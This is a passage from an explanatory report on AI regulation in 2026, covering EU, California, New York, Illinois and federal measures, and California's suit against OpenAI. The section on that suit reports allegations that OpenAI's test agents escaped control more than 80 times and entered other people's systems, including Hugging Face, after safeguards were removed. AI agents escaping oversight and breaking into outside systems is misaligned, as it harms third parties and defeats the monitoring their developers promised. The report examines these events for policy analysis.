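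New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028. The table separates the duties and powers already in force in early December 2026 from those still to come.

| Status | Starts | Duty or power |
|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 | EU duties for new general-purpose models |
| In force | January 2026 | California's SB 53 |
| In force | 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement against developers of general-purpose models |
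| In force | 2 December 2026 | EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse |
| To come | January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act, and the start of California's SB 813 |
| To come | May 2027 | California's criteria for verification organisations |
| To come | August 2027 | EU duties for older general-purpose models |
| To come | December 2027 and August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk systems |
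| To come | 2028 | Annual audits in Illinois |
| To come | January 2029 | California's ban on audits by unregistered auditors |

California may add to this list. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to consult experts on stricter measures. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), these are outside verifiers working inside frontier companies, outside checks of the documents that SB 53 requires, an emergency shutoff for models, and a wider definition of a reportable incident. The recommendations were due on 16 November. The order also brought forward the criteria for verification organisations from January 2028 to May 2027.

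### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, a lawyers' summary published by Mondaq, contrasts this preference for self-regulation with the dozens of AI and privacy bills that California's legislature had passed a month earlier.

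The accord took effect faster than any law could have, and it includes a chipmaker that laws for frontier developers mostly do not reach. Its value depends on whether anybody could show that a signatory had broken it. A company that hires an auditor, shows the auditor one product and keeps the report secret has arguably kept its promise. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would make testing compulsory. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) lists among the bill's supporters Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who called for a committee vote in September.

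### Enforcement in Europe

In late August, within a month of gaining investigatory powers under the EU AI Act, the AI Office sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

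By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies and had found no violations and issued no fines. Arab 48 says those replies were about safety and security, but the number matches the second set of requests, so the Commission may have asked far fewer companies about safety. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information than they had volunteered.

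The newest rule, an EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission had by then published only draft guidelines on how the ban applies, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. On the first day, the Commission used a different law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they do about apps that create such images.

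### California's suit against OpenAI

In September 2026, California announced a formal investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, demanded records at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* (2026), a Turkish report based on the BBC's, calls it the first suit of its kind by an American state, although at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users.

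California's suit claims that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards and by letting agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The court may have to weigh that danger against the social value of the tests to decide the nuisance claim. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California considers the danger greater.

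The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, assured the public that it was testing them under constant oversight, and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. Staff let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June, which supports the last allegation. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and many may have harmed nobody. Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with material already public.

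OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and promises to keep working with the Attorney General. The comparison helps OpenAI only partly, because a problem that everyone has may be hard to avoid but is also easier to foresee. However, most of the other companies' incidents became public after July, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen that month. In Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and speed before safety.

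According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it discovered its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, its own staff made the connection first and then called Hugging Face. Both companies have records of that call, so this factual disagreement should be easy to settle.

California asks the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each, the fines would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count many more if, for example, it treated each misleading statement as a violation. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter most. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on these requests.

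The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws but does not mention SB 53. State officials had already said that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. California's nuisance law, a general rule dating from 1872, may therefore reach an event that the state's new law for frontier models did not cover. Bonta also has influence through OpenAI's restructuring, which needed his approval in October 2025. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced that he had secured concessions, including one that the company would prioritise safety.

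### Could anyone tell if a rule had failed?

These laws require developers to state their claims, watch the results and correct mistakes. Legislators seldom do the same for the laws themselves. SB 53 is meant to inform the public and the state about serious risks, but nobody has said what result would show that it is failing to do so. One simple measure is the share of serious incidents that are reported to the state. If independent researchers found 20 in a year and the state had already received reports of eight of them, the law would be catching roughly 40% of such incidents, assuming the ones researchers find are typical. Legislators could decide in advance what figure would make them change the reporting rule.

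Review dates are more common. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. If OpenAI kept releasing a new version every 11 weeks, it would release about 19 between two of those reports. The reports are to give particular attention to the authorities' resources, the penalties, the standards and the number of companies entering the market. This information would show how busy the regulators were and how businesses had responded, but not how much harm the law had prevented. California's Department of Technology must advise each year from 2027 on whether SB 53's definitions need updating.

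Measuring that harm is difficult. Campbell would have compared states that had a new law with states that did not, but the same few developers serve all of them, so Illinois' audits will affect models that people use in Texas. A comparison over time has the flaw he found in Connecticut, because governments are adopting rules after an unusually bad summer and 2027 might be calmer even without them. Reported incidents might instead rise because companies have started looking for them. Auditors could avoid some of this confusion by planting similar faults in developers' systems every year and checking whether the developers get better at finding them.

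Legislatures sometimes correct themselves. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability and annual outside audits. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that his September order revives some of the bill's measures, including the shutoff. Only nine months after SB 53 took effect, he also asked how to widen its reporting duty, which had not covered the summer's break-ins. In September California also replaced its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a children's privacy law that a federal judge had blocked in 2023, with a stricter law.

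A sunset clause would make the legislature reconsider the law, which would expire on a set date unless renewed. Texas has applied such clauses to most of its state agencies since 1977. But regulated companies could then get rid of the law just by blocking the renewal vote. Campbell's alternative, announcing in advance what will replace a policy if it fails, seems safer. Illinois could promise to replace its audits with a different kind if three years of them reveal no serious fault that the developers had missed. The legislature would have to allow for deterrence, since companies may fix faults because they expect an audit.

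### Writing standards before the methods are mature

The argument for waiting to set standards is that a standard can keep a bad method in use. OpenAI recommended the coding test SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation within months. If a standard had named that test, companies might have had to keep running it until a committee finished a revision, and ISO normally reviews a standard only every five years.

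Instead of naming a test, a standard can require developers to report how many trials they ran, how many failed, how long experts worked on elicitation and how many planted faults they found. These requirements don't become outdated when a benchmark does. Kaur found that developers rarely publish even the first two figures. The two California legislators behind the audit laws proposed a state commission that could have kept such requirements current. It would have published voluntary standards that "evolve alongside advances in technology", according to their joint announcement, *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* (EIN Presswire). The enacted law replaced the commission with working groups that will help a state agency identify standards.

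Compulsory checks can also discourage companies from looking for problems beyond what the law requires. Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Jefferson Public Radio that an organisation which assesses itself only to satisfy the law tends to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to get deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries more about companies that test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Both can be right, depending on what the minimum is. A company can sign a statement that it has a monitoring process without showing whether the process works, but if it must report what share of planted violations the monitor caught, even a reluctant company has to test it.

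Companies can also influence the drafting. Standards committees depend on volunteers whose employers pay for their time, and a large developer can afford years of meetings more easily than a patients' group can. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half the members of the European AI committee came from companies or consultancies. Excluding them would remove many of the people who know how the systems work. Governments could instead pay independent experts to take part, and could publish who proposed each change. This is more urgent because small groups are finishing Europe's late standards, so fewer people will see the arguments.

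Rules lag furthest behind when they describe particular events, as SB 53's reporting duty does. A general duty stays useful longer, as the use of a nuisance law from 1872 suggests, but developers have less idea what it requires, and a court may take years to decide whether they complied, by which time the model will no longer be in use. A regulator can combine the two by writing a general duty and putting the details in guidance that it can change quickly, roughly as the AI Act and its Code of Practice do.

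Voluntary commitments change faster than any of these, but the company that made them decides how they change. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because nobody else had a say. Such promises can still have legal consequences. In its first claim against OpenAI, California alleges in part that the company's public assurances were false. If the claim succeeds, other companies will have a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer and vaguer ones. SB 53 partly prevents the latter by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, although they still decide how much it promises.
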